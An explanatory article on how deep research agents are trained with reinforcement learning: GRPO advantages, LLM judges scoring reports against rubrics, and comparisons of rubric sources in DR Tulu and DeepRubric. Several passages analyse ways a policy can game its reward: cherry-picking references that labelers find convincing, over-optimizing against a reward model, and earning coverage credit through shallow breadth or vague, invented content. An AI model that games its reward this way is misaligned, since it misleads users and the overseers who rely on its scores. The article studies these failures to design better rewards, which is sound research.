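# Rewarding long-form research reports and deep research agents

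## Research agents, their reports, and why no automatic check fits them

A deep research agent is a language model that takes a question, plans an investigation, searches the web or a library of papers, reads what it finds and writes an answer with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one, and several universities and companies have released open versions. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers train these agents, describes two products, a concise answer for questions that have an objective one and a structured report with citations for open questions. Both require much the same searching and reading, but training differs because a program can compare a short answer with a stored correct one, and no such reference exists for a report. Developers who want better reports therefore have to construct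 a score that stands in for quality, and training pushes the agent towards whatever that score measures.

### One question through the loop

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) print a run in which their open agent is asked how the narrow and broad approaches to corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting differ in scope and in the stakeholders they address. The agent can take four kinds of action: think, call a search tool, write the answer, and cite sources within the answer. Everything it writes and everything the tools return is added to the end of one text, which is the input for its next step.

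The agent first split the question into what a CSR report covers and whom it is for, and drafted a search plan. It then searched Google using little more than the question's keywords. The search returned a list of snippets, each with a title, a web address, a sentence or two of text and an identifier. Snippet d7607bb2-0, from a journal article, included the statement that the choice of approach depends partly on normative views about scope and target audience. The agent then sorted the useful snippets from the weak ones, listed what was missing and searched for AA1000AS, a standard with a principle on engaging stakeholders. A third search returned comparisons of two reporting standards, GRI (for a broad audience) and SASB (mainly for investors). The agent had planned at least four searches but stopped after three, noted that it had found no paper defining the two terms outright, and wrote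 its answer.

In the finished answer, the agent puts tags with snippet identifiers after its claims. For the claim that a narrow report may keep to legally required disclosures, it cites d7607bb2-6, a snippet about securities law that a reader can look up. Other citations give weaker support. For the claim that narrow reports mainly address investors, regulators and creditors, the agent cites d7607bb2-0 again, among others, but the returned text of that snippet names none of these groups. A simple program can confirm that the identifier exists, but recognizing that the snippet doesn't support the claim requires understanding both.

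### How a score changes the model

A rollout is one complete attempt of this kind, from first thought to final report, and the policy is the model being trained. Reinforcement learning scores the policy's rollouts and makes the choices behind high-scoring ones more likely. Supervised training gives the model example runs to copy. Li and colleagues argue that this leaves it little chance to learn from failed tools and useless search results. Reinforcement learning needs only questions and a way to score the rollouts, so no expert has to write an ideal run.

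*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task formally. The state is all the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward is zero at every step except the last, when the agent submits its answer. A run with several searches and pages of prose therefore receives a single number as its reward.

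The usual method for turning that number into a change in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The policy attempts the same question several times, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i receives the advantage

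$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. Suppose the policy writes four reports on the CSR question and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.224.

| Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 | strong push away from this rollout |
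| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 | mild push away |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 | mild push towards |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 | strong push towards |

*OR Else* (2026) points out that conventions for the standard deviation vary. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G, for instance, shrinks the outer advantages here to 1.16. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all scores in a group are identical.

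In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Training therefore raises the probability of every query, thought and sentence in the report that scored 0.8, including any citation that supports nothing. It also lowers the probability of a good paragraph in the report that scored 0.4. Shao and colleagues exclude the text that tools return, since the policy did not write it. To limit each update, GRPO uses clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio. With the limit at 0.2, once a token in a good report is 1.2 times as likely as when the policy wrote it, making it more likely does not improve the objective. GRPO also penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

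GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so only score differences within the group provide a training signal. Adding 0.1 to all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged. If all four reports get the same score, whether 0.9 or 0.1, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal.

Because the division is by the spread, which shrinks along with the differences between scores, scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 produce the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 (apart from the effect of that small constant). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias for questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, where the low spread inflates the advantages. When four reports are about equally good, scoring noise of a few hundredths can therefore influence the model as strongly as a real difference in quality would.

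GRPO is not the only option. Wan and colleagues needed fewer samples with a relative called RLOO, though on questions with short answers.

### Short answers have a key

The simplest reward for a factual question is exact match, which gives 1 if the agent's answer is identical to the stored answer and 0 otherwise. Wan and colleagues call this too strict because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Many agents instead train on the F1 score, which measures word overlap. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words in the agent's answer that occur in the stored answer) and recall (the share of words in the stored answer that occur in the agent's answer).

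F1 can score a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the key is "12 March 1930". The correct answer "12th of March 1930" shares two words with it, "March" and "1930", for a precision of 2/4, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.57. The wrong answer "14 March 1930" also shares two words but scores 0.67. Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with a language model's judgment, and their agent improved substantially. A cheap model agreed with the stronger one they used for testing in 97.62% of cases. But these models were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether two short phrases meant the same.

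The CSR question has nothing like that. One good report might build on AA1000AS and GRI, another on securities law and the economics of disclosure, and the two could share few sentences. Word overlap with either one would only measure how closely a new report resembles it. A reward for short answers also doesn't measure whether an agent cites its sources, or how it orders and explains a page of findings.

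Most open agents of 2025 learned from short questions all the same. Shao and colleagues asked several of them for full reports and scored the results on four benchmarks:

- ScholarQA-CS2 asks for syntheses of scientific literature and includes citation quality in its score.
- ResearchQA takes scholarly questions, and the criteria for grading them, from survey articles in 75 fields.
- DeepResearch Bench sets general research tasks that call for long reports.
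- HealthBench poses healthcare questions and takes points off for harmful content.

| System | DeepResearch Bench | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-7B | 9.5 | 22.2 | −0.1 |
| ASearcher-Web-7B | 7.8 | 26.9 | −13.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 40.6 | 46.5 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval | 33.3 | 40.4 | 16.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.9 | 79.6 | 53.8 |

The first three systems trained mainly on short answers. Search-R1-7B and ASearcher did worse than Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size that was given retrieved documents but had no training as a research agent. Tongyi did much better, scoring 40.6 on DeepResearch Bench, about six points below OpenAI's product, so a larger model can write a passable report without practice in writing them. On ScholarQA-CS2, Tongyi trails OpenAI's product by 33 points. None of the open agents in the comparison gave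 any citations, so they all scored zero on the citation part.

These systems differ in size and in the models they started from, and the testers had their own agent to promote, so the table cannot isolate the effect of short-answer training. The same team's supervised training gives a cleaner comparison because it held the starting model fixed. Leaving out the examples of long answers lowered scores substantially on every report benchmark, while leaving out the short ones hardly changed them. That experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it also suggests that practice on short answers does not reliably carry over to reports.

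### Scoring without a key

This problem predates the term "deep research". In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web through text commands such as searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. The quoted passages became the references for a paragraph-long answer. Automatic measures of word overlap reveal little about the quality of answers that long, so the team showed contractors two answers to the same question, each with its references, and asked them to choose the better one. They collected about 21,500 comparisons and used most of them to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people will prefer.

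Its best system generated 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest, without using reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less. The team named over-optimization as one possible reason, meaning that the policy finds answers that the reward model rates higher than people would.

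*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system that DeepMind trained to back each answer with a verbatim quotation. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The best versions met both conditions for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations.

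References make a rater's work much easier, since checking a claim against a passage takes less knowledge than checking whether it is true. But references can also mislead the rater. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even where these do not fairly reflect the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question. GopherCite's reward model received only the quotation that the policy had selected, so it could not recognize an excerpt that misrepresented its source. A claim can also be false even when its reference supports it. Menick and colleagues found no gain in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because a document somewhere may well support a false claim.

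People can compare paragraphs, at a price. A report runs to pages with dozens of claims, and training calls for scores on many thousands of reports. Recent recipes therefore hand the scoring to a judge, a language model that reads the report and grades it against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for that particular question. Shao and colleagues write the score of a report y on a question x as

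$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k \cdot \text{Judge}(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

where r_k is a criterion and w_k its weight. The judge takes one criterion at a time, with instructions to ignore everything else about the report, and returns 0, 0.5 or 1. Weights can be negative, for faults. The denominator adds up the positive weights only, so a report that meets every positive criterion in full and shows no fault scores exactly 1.

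A made-up rubric for the CSR question might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that narrow reporting can mean keeping to legally required disclosure | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Names the audience of each approach | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Illustrates each approach with a reporting standard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pads the answer with passages copied from sources | −2 | 1 | −2 |

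The contributions sum to 3 and the positive weights to 6, so the report scores 0.5. Without the copied passages it would have scored 5/6, or 0.83. A report that only copied would score −2/6, or −0.33. Negative criteria are also why ASearcher scored below zero on HealthBench.

For the last criterion, the judge must give a 1 when the fault is present. But *DR Tulu* instructs the judge to rate how "appropriate" the report is given the criterion, so a judge could give a padded report a 0, and the penalty would not apply.

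If all four reports in a group explain the point about legal disclosure, the first criterion adds 0.5 to every score, and GRPO cancels that 0.5 when it subtracts the group's mean. The policy therefore learns only from criteria that some reports in the group satisfy better than others.

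## Deciding what a report must cover

The choice of criteria limits what the policy can learn, because it learns only from criteria on which its own reports differ. Most criteria concern content, the facts, topics or comparisons that a good report would contain. Coverage is the share of that content that a report contains. It has the same formula as the rubric score S(x, y), except that both sums include only content criteria with positive weights. The padded CSR report scored 0.5 on its rubric but had a coverage of 5/6, because coverage doesn't count copied passages against a report.

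Nobody has a complete list of what a good report should contain, so a judge measures coverage of whatever list it receives. If the CSR rubric leaves out AA1000AS, the assurance standard that the agent looked up in its second search, a report gets no credit for explaining it well. The policy also learns to write about any pointless item the rubric contains.

### Naming a topic or stating a fact

Shao and colleagues divide criteria by how much they commit to. An assertive criterion states the specific content that the report should have. A descriptive criterion only names a topic for the report to discuss. Here is one of each for the CSR question:

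- Descriptive: the report discusses which audiences the GRI and SASB standards address.
- Assertive: the report states that GRI addresses a broad audience and SASB mainly investors.

Suppose a policy searches badly and writes, "SASB designed its standards for trade unions, whereas GRI writes mainly for banks." Both claims are made up. The sentence can still satisfy the descriptive criterion because it discusses the audiences of the two standards, but it fails the assertive criterion, which gives the judge the correct answer to compare it with.

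The rubric judge in DR Tulu receives only the question, the report and one criterion, so it has no documents to check the invented sentence against. It might still mark the sentence down if it learned in training who uses SASB.

Assertive criteria also have flaws. A policy that guesses "investors" without reading anything on the subject gets full credit, and only a false sentence can satisfy a false criterion.

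The line between the two kinds is also less sharp than the definition suggests. Shao and colleagues give "The response should mention benchmarks A and B" as an example of an assertive criterion. But to count such criteria, they prompted a language model with web search to exclude any that only require a report to mention or explain something, and to keep those that make a claim that could be true or false. The benchmark example could be kept or excluded under these instructions, so their counts probably cover a somewhat narrower class than their definition.

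### Sources of criteria

The easiest way to decide what a report must cover is to use one general rubric for every question. Shao and colleagues tested a rubric from the evaluation of WebThinker, another research agent, that covers comprehensiveness, thoroughness, factuality and coherence. The judge gives a single mark for all four together on a three-step scale. The policy writes eight reports on each question, and several of them will presumably get the same mark.

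A closed-book rubric is specific to the question, but the model writes it without consulting sources. Although the model can predict what a report on corporate reporting usually discusses, it can include only facts it recalls from its training data, and nothing newer.

For a search-based rubric, a program first sends the question to a search tool and passes the top ten results to the model that writes the criteria. The DR Tulu prompt requires at least five criteria that are critical to the answer, with each specific point tied to a retrieved snippet. Of the search-based criteria, 56% were worded assertively, compared with 22% of the closed-book ones.

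The same prompt also has the model bundle several precise requirements into each criterion. This makes the scores somewhat coarser, since the judge can only return 0, 0.5 or 1 for the whole bundle. A report that meets one of four requirements and a report that meets three may both get 0.5.

A single search using the user's own words may miss a lot. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) treat writing a rubric as a research task. An agent searches over several rounds, basing later queries on earlier findings, and collects facts, structural requirements and common mistakes. A model then turns these into criteria that each check a single point. The judge marks each criterion 0 or 1, and the reward is the unweighted average.

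An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 questions, using rubrics that GPT-5 researched and wrote, scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearch Bench, ahead of every model of similar size in the comparison, including DR Tulu. Shao and colleagues report higher scores for DR Tulu in their own tests (75.7 and 45.4), so the ranking depends on the test set-up. Rubrics from Gemini gave better results than those from GPT-5 on LocalSearchBench, which tests local search, and on the science questions of GPQA, so the choice of rubric writer also matters. These comparisons do not show how much several rounds of search help beyond a single round.

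People can also write the criteria. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark of 101 questions with 20 to 43 criteria each, 2,593 in total. They used no language models to write the criteria because they were concerned that people who only review a model's draft would anchor on it. One person drafted each question and its rubric, a second reviewed them and worked through revisions with the first, and a third made the final adjustments. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. A weight of ±4 or ±5 marks a criterion as mandatory, and negative weights penalize likely errors and digressions.

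The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human labour, or about 28 hours per question. At that rate, writing rubrics for the roughly 9,000 questions used in DR Tulu's reinforcement learning would take some 250,000 hours, well over a hundred working years. The benchmark's expert writers had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and were skilled at designing tasks. They kept to domains they knew, but they were not specialists in each question's subject.

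People contribute by noticing what the question leaves unsaid. An informed reader would expect a good explanation of a medical treatment to cover side effects and costs, even though the request doesn't mention them, and ResearchRubrics has a category for such implicit requirements. Even Google's and OpenAI's deep research products met less than 68% of the ResearchRubrics criteria on average. Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents missing implicit context and reasoning poorly about the material they found.

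### DR Tulu's comparison of fixed rubrics

Shao and colleagues trained the same starting model for 500 steps with each of the three automatic kinds of rubric. They left out the criteria that DR Tulu normally adds during training, so the rubrics stayed fixed.

| Rubric in training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
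| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The average scores rise as expected from general to closed-book to search-based rubrics, but the results on individual benchmarks are less encouraging. With search-based rubrics, the model gained 9.4 points on ScholarQA-CS2 and 0.4 on HealthBench, lost 1.7 on ResearchQA and stayed level on DeepResearch Bench. General and closed-book rubrics lowered the score on every benchmark except ScholarQA-CS2.

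ScholarQA-CS2 was the benchmark most likely to show a gain. All the training questions came from OpenScholar, a project that uses scientific papers to answer questions, so they resembled this benchmark more than the others. DR Tulu's training also includes a separate reward for citations, which count towards the ScholarQA-CS2 score. Even with the general rubric, which contains no information about any particular question, the score rose by 7.2 points. Much of the improvement therefore probably has little to do with what the criteria listed.

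The advantage of searching over not searching comes mostly from HealthBench, where the search-based run finished 3.1 points above the closed-book run. It finished 1.7 points ahead on DeepResearch Bench, and the two runs differed by less than half a point on the other two benchmarks. In effect, better criteria limited the damage that training on scientific questions did elsewhere. Five hundred steps is also early in training, since the full DR Tulu run lasted 4,000.

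### Writing the question last

All the rubrics so far start from a finished question, and the rubric's writer has to infer what a good answer would include. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first establishes what a collection of documents can answer, then writes a question and a rubric to fit.

1. **Seed topic.** A program samples a topic, here black holes, from a copy of Wikipedia or from OpenScholar's collection of papers. A language model turns it into a broad question, such as how astronomers know that black holes exist, and a retriever fetches documents on it.
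2. **Evidence tree.** The broad question becomes the root of a tree. The model reads the documents and proposes up to six narrower questions, perhaps on the orbits of nearby stars, on gravitational waves and on attempts to take a picture. The program retrieves documents for each and keeps only those questions that the documents can support. It then repeats the process, with fewer branches lower down, to a maximum depth of 3. The prompt requires at least one question each on alternatives, on risks or failures and on quantitative evidence. The finished trees average about 55 nodes, of which 39 are leaves, meaning questions with no further branches.
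3. **Criteria and question.** The model selects about five leaves that cover different aspects of the topic. It merges them step by step into one research question and, in the same pass, writes the criteria. A factual criterion must rest on documents from the selected leaves, so the leaf about pictures might yield a criterion on whether anyone has taken one. A logical criterion concerns a comparison or a conclusion and has no document attached. An average rubric has seven criteria, of which 58% are factual.
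4. **Verification.** A second model, GPT-5.1, checks whether the evidence supports the criteria, whether they fit the question and whether any are redundant. It then keeps, revises or drops the pair. In a revision it may use only evidence from the selected leaves.

GPT-5.1 revised 91.5% of the 9,838 generated pairs, dropped 7.9% and passed only 0.6% unchanged, which left 9,064 for training. The most common main reason for a revision, in 56% of cases, was a mismatch between the question and its criteria. Evidently the two often need repair before they match, even though the method's selling point is that they match because both come from the same tree of evidence.

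Repairing the criteria by matching them closely to the question could also remove implicit requirements, because the question doesn't mention them. Sharma and colleagues found agents missing requirements of this kind.

To measure what the tree contributes, Zhu and colleagues trained variants that differed only in their rubrics, each for 75 steps.

| Rubric in training | ScholarQA-CS2 | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
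|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, revised by GPT-5.1 (full method) | 85.1 | 74.2 | 41.9 | 67.1 |
| Tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0 | 76.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 |
| Tree, without revision | 83.8 | 73.2 | 39.9 | 65.6 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 70.4 | 40.7 | 64.8 |
| Search-based | 80.6 | 72.1 | 37.3 | 63.3 |

The full method leads the closed-book variant by 2.3 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of the signal comes from the tree, because DeepSeek-V3.2, which had built the trees, did almost as well as GPT-5.1 at the revisions. This shows that the method doesn't need a stronger model as a verifier, but not that the tree matters more than the revising. Without any revision, the lead over closed-book rubrics shrinks to 0.8 points, and on DeepResearch Bench it disappears. However, GPT-5.1 had also rewritten many of the questions, so the unrevised criteria may have fitted them badly, which would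 understate the tree's contribution.

All five variants trained on questions from the trees, so the table compares ways of writing criteria for those questions. It cannot show whether an agent learns more from questions from the trees than from questions asked by real people.

### The corruption test

Benchmark scores measure a rubric's quality only indirectly, so Zhu and colleagues also tested whether scores fall when a report becomes less accurate. Their trained agent, DeepRubric-8B, wrote one report for each of 750 questions. They made a corrupted copy of each report by replacing three to five facts with plausible errors: a different name, a wrong date, or "was" in place of "was not". The copies kept the length, structure and style of the originals. A judge scored both versions with the question's tree-based rubric and again with a search-based rubric.

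The judge ranked the original above its corrupted copy in 93.87% of 750 pairs with tree-based rubrics and 86.80% with search-based rubrics, counting a tie as half. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 5.20 to 8.93 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result fits the earlier argument about assertive criteria, since a judge is unlikely to notice a wrong year if the criterion only names a topic. But the experiment's design favours the tree-based rubrics in two ways. DeepRubric-8B was trained on questions from the same pool with tree-based rubrics as its reward, so its reports probably state the facts that those criteria check. DeepRubric's judge also receives supporting documents with each factual criterion, and these may have helped the judge as much as the wording did.

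The test did not include closed-book rubrics, although training with them had produced a better agent than training with search-based ones in the same paper. It would be useful to know whether closed-book rubrics also catch more errors, or whether catching errors matters less for training than expected. The test also doesn't measure coverage, because the corrupted copies contained wrong facts but weren't missing any.

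### Search-based against closed-book

Using search-based rubrics instead of closed-book ones raised the average score by 1.2 points in DR Tulu's comparison but lowered it by about 1.4 points in DeepRubric's. The results differ partly because they are averages over different benchmarks. The table gives the score with search-based rubrics minus the score with closed-book rubrics.

| Benchmark | DR Tulu, 500 steps | DeepRubric, 75 steps |
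|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| ResearchQA | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | +1.7 | −3.4 |
| HealthBench | +3.1 | not tested |

Without HealthBench, the advantage of search-based rubrics in DR Tulu's comparison falls to 0.5 points. In both studies, closed-book rubrics were ahead on ScholarQA-CS2 and search-based rubrics were ahead on ResearchQA. The studies disagree only on DeepResearch Bench, where their setups differed. Shao and colleagues used 100 questions in English and Chinese with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, while Zhu and colleagues used the 50 English questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both studies report a single score per variant without a margin of error, so a difference of a point or two may be noise.

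Of the other differences that could matter, the data looks most important. DR Tulu's questions came from real users, whereas each of DeepRubric's combines about five leaves of a tree, and each leaf covers a different aspect of the topic. A single search with such a composite question may return documents on only one or two aspects. A model that writes criteria from those documents could then neglect the rest, while a model without documents would work through the question as written. This would explain why searching helped in one study and hurt in the other, but neither team tested it. One test would be to run a separate search for each part of the question and see whether searching still hurts.

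DR Tulu and DeepRubric also used different judges. DR Tulu trained against GPT-4.1-mini, which scores each criterion on a three-step scale. DeepRubric used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a five-step scale and explicitly told it not to reward "merely mentioning related topics". A strict instruction like this may make up for vague criteria, so it may help closed-book rubrics most.

Finally, the training lengths are not comparable. DR Tulu's training ran for 500 steps of 256 rollouts (128,000 in total), while DeepRubric's ran for 75 steps of 512 rollouts (38,400 in total). A policy needs time to learn that vague or invented content can satisfy vague criteria, so a closed-book rubric might look good early and do worse later. This is a guess, and testing it would require training DeepRubric's variants for longer.

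The two studies support the claim that search makes criteria more specific, but they do not establish that one search before writing the criteria produces a better training reward. In DeepRubric's comparison, the best results came from criteria based on documents about each part of the question. It is unclear how far that advantage holds for questions that people wrote.

### When a listed point is wrong

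Coverage scoring assumes that a good report contains every listed point, and the black-hole example shows how that assumption can fail. DeepRubric's copy of Wikipedia dates from December 2018, and the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio observatories, published the first image of a black hole in April 2019. The leaf about pictures could therefore produce a criterion that a report should state that no such image exists.

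Consider three reports. One repeats the old claim, another leaves the point out because its author found the newer evidence, and a third reports the 2019 image and explains that older sources are out of date. Their marks depend on how the criterion is worded:

| Criterion | Repeats the claim | Leaves it out | Corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that no image of a black hole exists | 1 | 0 | 0 |
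| Discusses whether an image of a black hole exists | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not claim that no image of a black hole exists | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| States that astronomers published an image in 2019 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The outdated assertive criterion rewards the only report that is wrong. The descriptive criterion accepts the correction but gives the error the same credit. This is the reverse of the trade union example. Assertive criteria catch more invented claims, but they do more harm when the criteria themselves are false.

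Mei and colleagues include criteria like the third wording in their rubrics, such as that a response should not claim a wrong running time for a standard algorithm. Of the four wordings, only this one does not penalize a report for leaving the claim out. But it also gives full marks to an agent that never looked into the matter. Neither the reader nor a judge that reads only the final report can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

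There is some reason to give no credit to a report that doesn't correct a common mistake, since readers who already believe it will otherwise keep believing it. If the listed mistake is an obscure one from a single document, correcting it only takes up space. The coverage formula counts both omissions as gaps.

One part of DeepRubric's design makes the outcome in the table's first row more likely. Its judge receives the supporting passage from 2018 along with the criterion, so even a judge that recalls the 2019 image sees a document that contradicts the correct report. This will seldom happen during training, because the policy searches the same old copy of Wikipedia and will rarely find the correction unless it is in OpenScholar's papers. With live search, as in DR Tulu, a newer source can contradict an older criterion at any time.

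When the conflict does occur in training, its effect can be large. Suppose that seven of eight reports repeat the false claim, one corrects it, and their scores are otherwise equal. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so the correct report gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, no matter how small the false criterion's weight is.

The prompt that generates DeepRubric's criteria tells the model to write negatively weighted criteria for misleading leaves, requiring a report to debunk or exclude the claim. But the verification prompt treats negative weights as a problem unless they are explicitly justified, and removing them was the main reason for 8.2% of revisions. The rubric reward formula allows only weights from 0 to 1.

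False criteria seem to be uncommon, but searching may not make them rarer. Shao and colleagues had a language model with web search check the assertive criteria, and it scored the closed-book ones at 94% accuracy and the search-based ones at 97%. But far more of the search-based criteria are assertive, so search-based rubrics contain roughly 1.7 false criteria per hundred, compared with 1.3 for closed-book rubrics. Both figures are probably too low, since the checker did not deduct for claims it could neither confirm nor refute.

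A better criterion for the hard case would require the report to determine whether an image exists and give evidence for its answer. The judge would then have to evaluate the cited sources, but DR Tulu's rubric judge doesn't have access to them.

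## Insight and superficial breadth

Insight is analysis that goes beyond any single source, such as a comparison, an explanation or a reasoned conclusion. For example, an agent that finds two conflicting sources on whether anyone has photographed a black hole has to compare them and decide which to believe. Coverage only counts how many of the listed points a report contains, regardless of whether the report analyzes them.

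Here are two made-up passages on the CSR question. One is an inventory of facts:

> GRI publishes reporting standards for a broad audience, while SASB's standards mainly serve investors. AA1000AS, an assurance standard, includes a principle on engaging stakeholders. Some companies disclose only what the law requires, and others cover more topics.

The other makes a comparison and reaches a conclusion:

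> SASB mainly serves investors, so a company using it can leave out pollution that will never affect its profits. GRI serves a broad audience, including neighbours who breathe that pollution. Because the audience determines what a report should cover, a company should choose its readers first.

Both passages are fluent and about 40 words long. The inventory covers more because it also mentions AA1000AS and legal disclosure, but only the comparison connects scope and stakeholders, the two halves of the question.

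### How partial credit favours breadth

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted content criteria, and a judge scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1. One report spends a single line on each point and gets 0.5 every time. Another treats four points fully and leaves out the other six.

| Report | Sum of scores | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ten one-line mentions | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 0.50 |
| Four full treatments | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0.40 |

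The report with ten mentions scores higher through superficial breadth, because it is credited for touching on many points briefly without treating any of them properly. If the group contains only these two reports, GRPO assigns them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 1 and 0.

The rubric rewards depth, since a report that treated all ten points fully would score 1, but depth earns less credit per word than breadth. If a mention takes 20 words and a full treatment takes 200, the first half of a criterion's credit takes 20 words and the second half takes another 180. A policy with limited space therefore scores best by mentioning every point before developing any of them.

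Ten brief mentions outscore four full treatments only if each mention earns more than 0.4. DeepRubric's five-step scale assigns 0.25 to content that is "mostly generic, weak, or poorly connected", so ten mentions graded that way would lose. The finer scale doesn't help if the judge still gives each mention half credit.

An average that penalizes low scores more heavily can give superficial breadth a larger advantage. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and news work. For everyday professional questions, the researchers combine scores from 1 to 7 on four to six criteria using a geometric mean, so one low score pulls down the whole result. Suppose the ten-point example used this scale, with 4 for a mention, 7 for a full treatment and 1 for an omission. The ordinary average would be 4.0 for breadth and 3.4 for depth, while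 the geometric mean would be 4.0 and 2.2. The geometric mean makes sense for Thomson's criteria because they describe qualities that every good answer needs, but on a list of topics it penalizes omissions much more than shallow treatment.

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) groups individual facts under the analysis they support. It collects the questions that recur in 3,079 Chinese financial research reports. For an oil and gas producer, one question is which capabilities give the firm an advantage and whether that advantage can last. An answer needs three results: a capability backed by checkable figures, a comparison with named competitors, and the conditions that could sustain or erode the advantage. Each result has its own yes-or-no checks and counts for a third of the question's score.

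A report that only lists production, reserves and costs can therefore earn at most a third, however many figures it adds. A report that compares the firm with an industry average instead of named competitors gets zero for the comparison, even if it passes some of the checks. The overall score also gives double weight to questions that fewer than half of the expert reports address, which Wang and colleagues had screened for analytical depth.

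### Depth as a separate score

DeepResearch Bench scores depth as a separate dimension. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) lists the benchmark's four dimensions as comprehensiveness (covering the key areas without important omissions), insight or depth (analysing causes, impacts and trends), instruction-following and readability. For each task, a judge model sets the weight of each dimension, including insight, averaging over several trials. It then writes detailed criteria within each dimension.

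Zhu and colleagues report these scores for the benchmark's 50 English questions:

| System | Comprehensiveness | Depth | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval | 29.4 | 27.0 | 41.1 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 41.7 | 41.8 | 41.3 |
| DeepRubric-8B | 41.7 | 41.8 | 42.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.8 | 45.2 | 47.1 |

The benchmark separates fluency from insight. Qwen3-8B is as readable as DR Tulu but scores almost 15 points lower on depth. Comprehensiveness and depth, however, rise together. Better agents may improve at both, or the judge may struggle to tell the two qualities apart.

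The definitions in other frameworks suggest that the judge's difficulty is at least part of it. The reward prompts of *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) score coverage and depth on separate five-point scales, but the top mark for depth goes to a text that "thoroughly explores all relevant aspects", which describes coverage. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) combines comprehensiveness and depth in a single criterion. It also has a separate scale for originality, which runs from obvious patchwork that relies on direct quotation to independent insights based on reworked material. This scale should catch copying, but it may miss an agent that paraphrases a dozen sources without connecting them.

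Zhu and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a DeepResearch Bench task to summarise the AI investments, initiatives and outputs of the major consulting firms, including products, client cases, strategy, talent programmes and future trends. DR Tulu identified a set of firms and gathered evidence on each. DeepRubric-8B started from an overall pattern and ended by giving the firms comparative roles: platform builders, large-scale adopters, and specialists in strategy and governance.

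| Dimension | DR Tulu-8B | DeepRubric-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 24.7 | 47.1 | 22.4 |
| Depth | 33.8 | 47.6 | 13.8 |
| Instruction-following | 37.5 | 54.2 | 16.7 |
| Readability | 37.2 | 38.5 | 1.3 |
| Overall | 32.6 | 47.6 | 15.0 |

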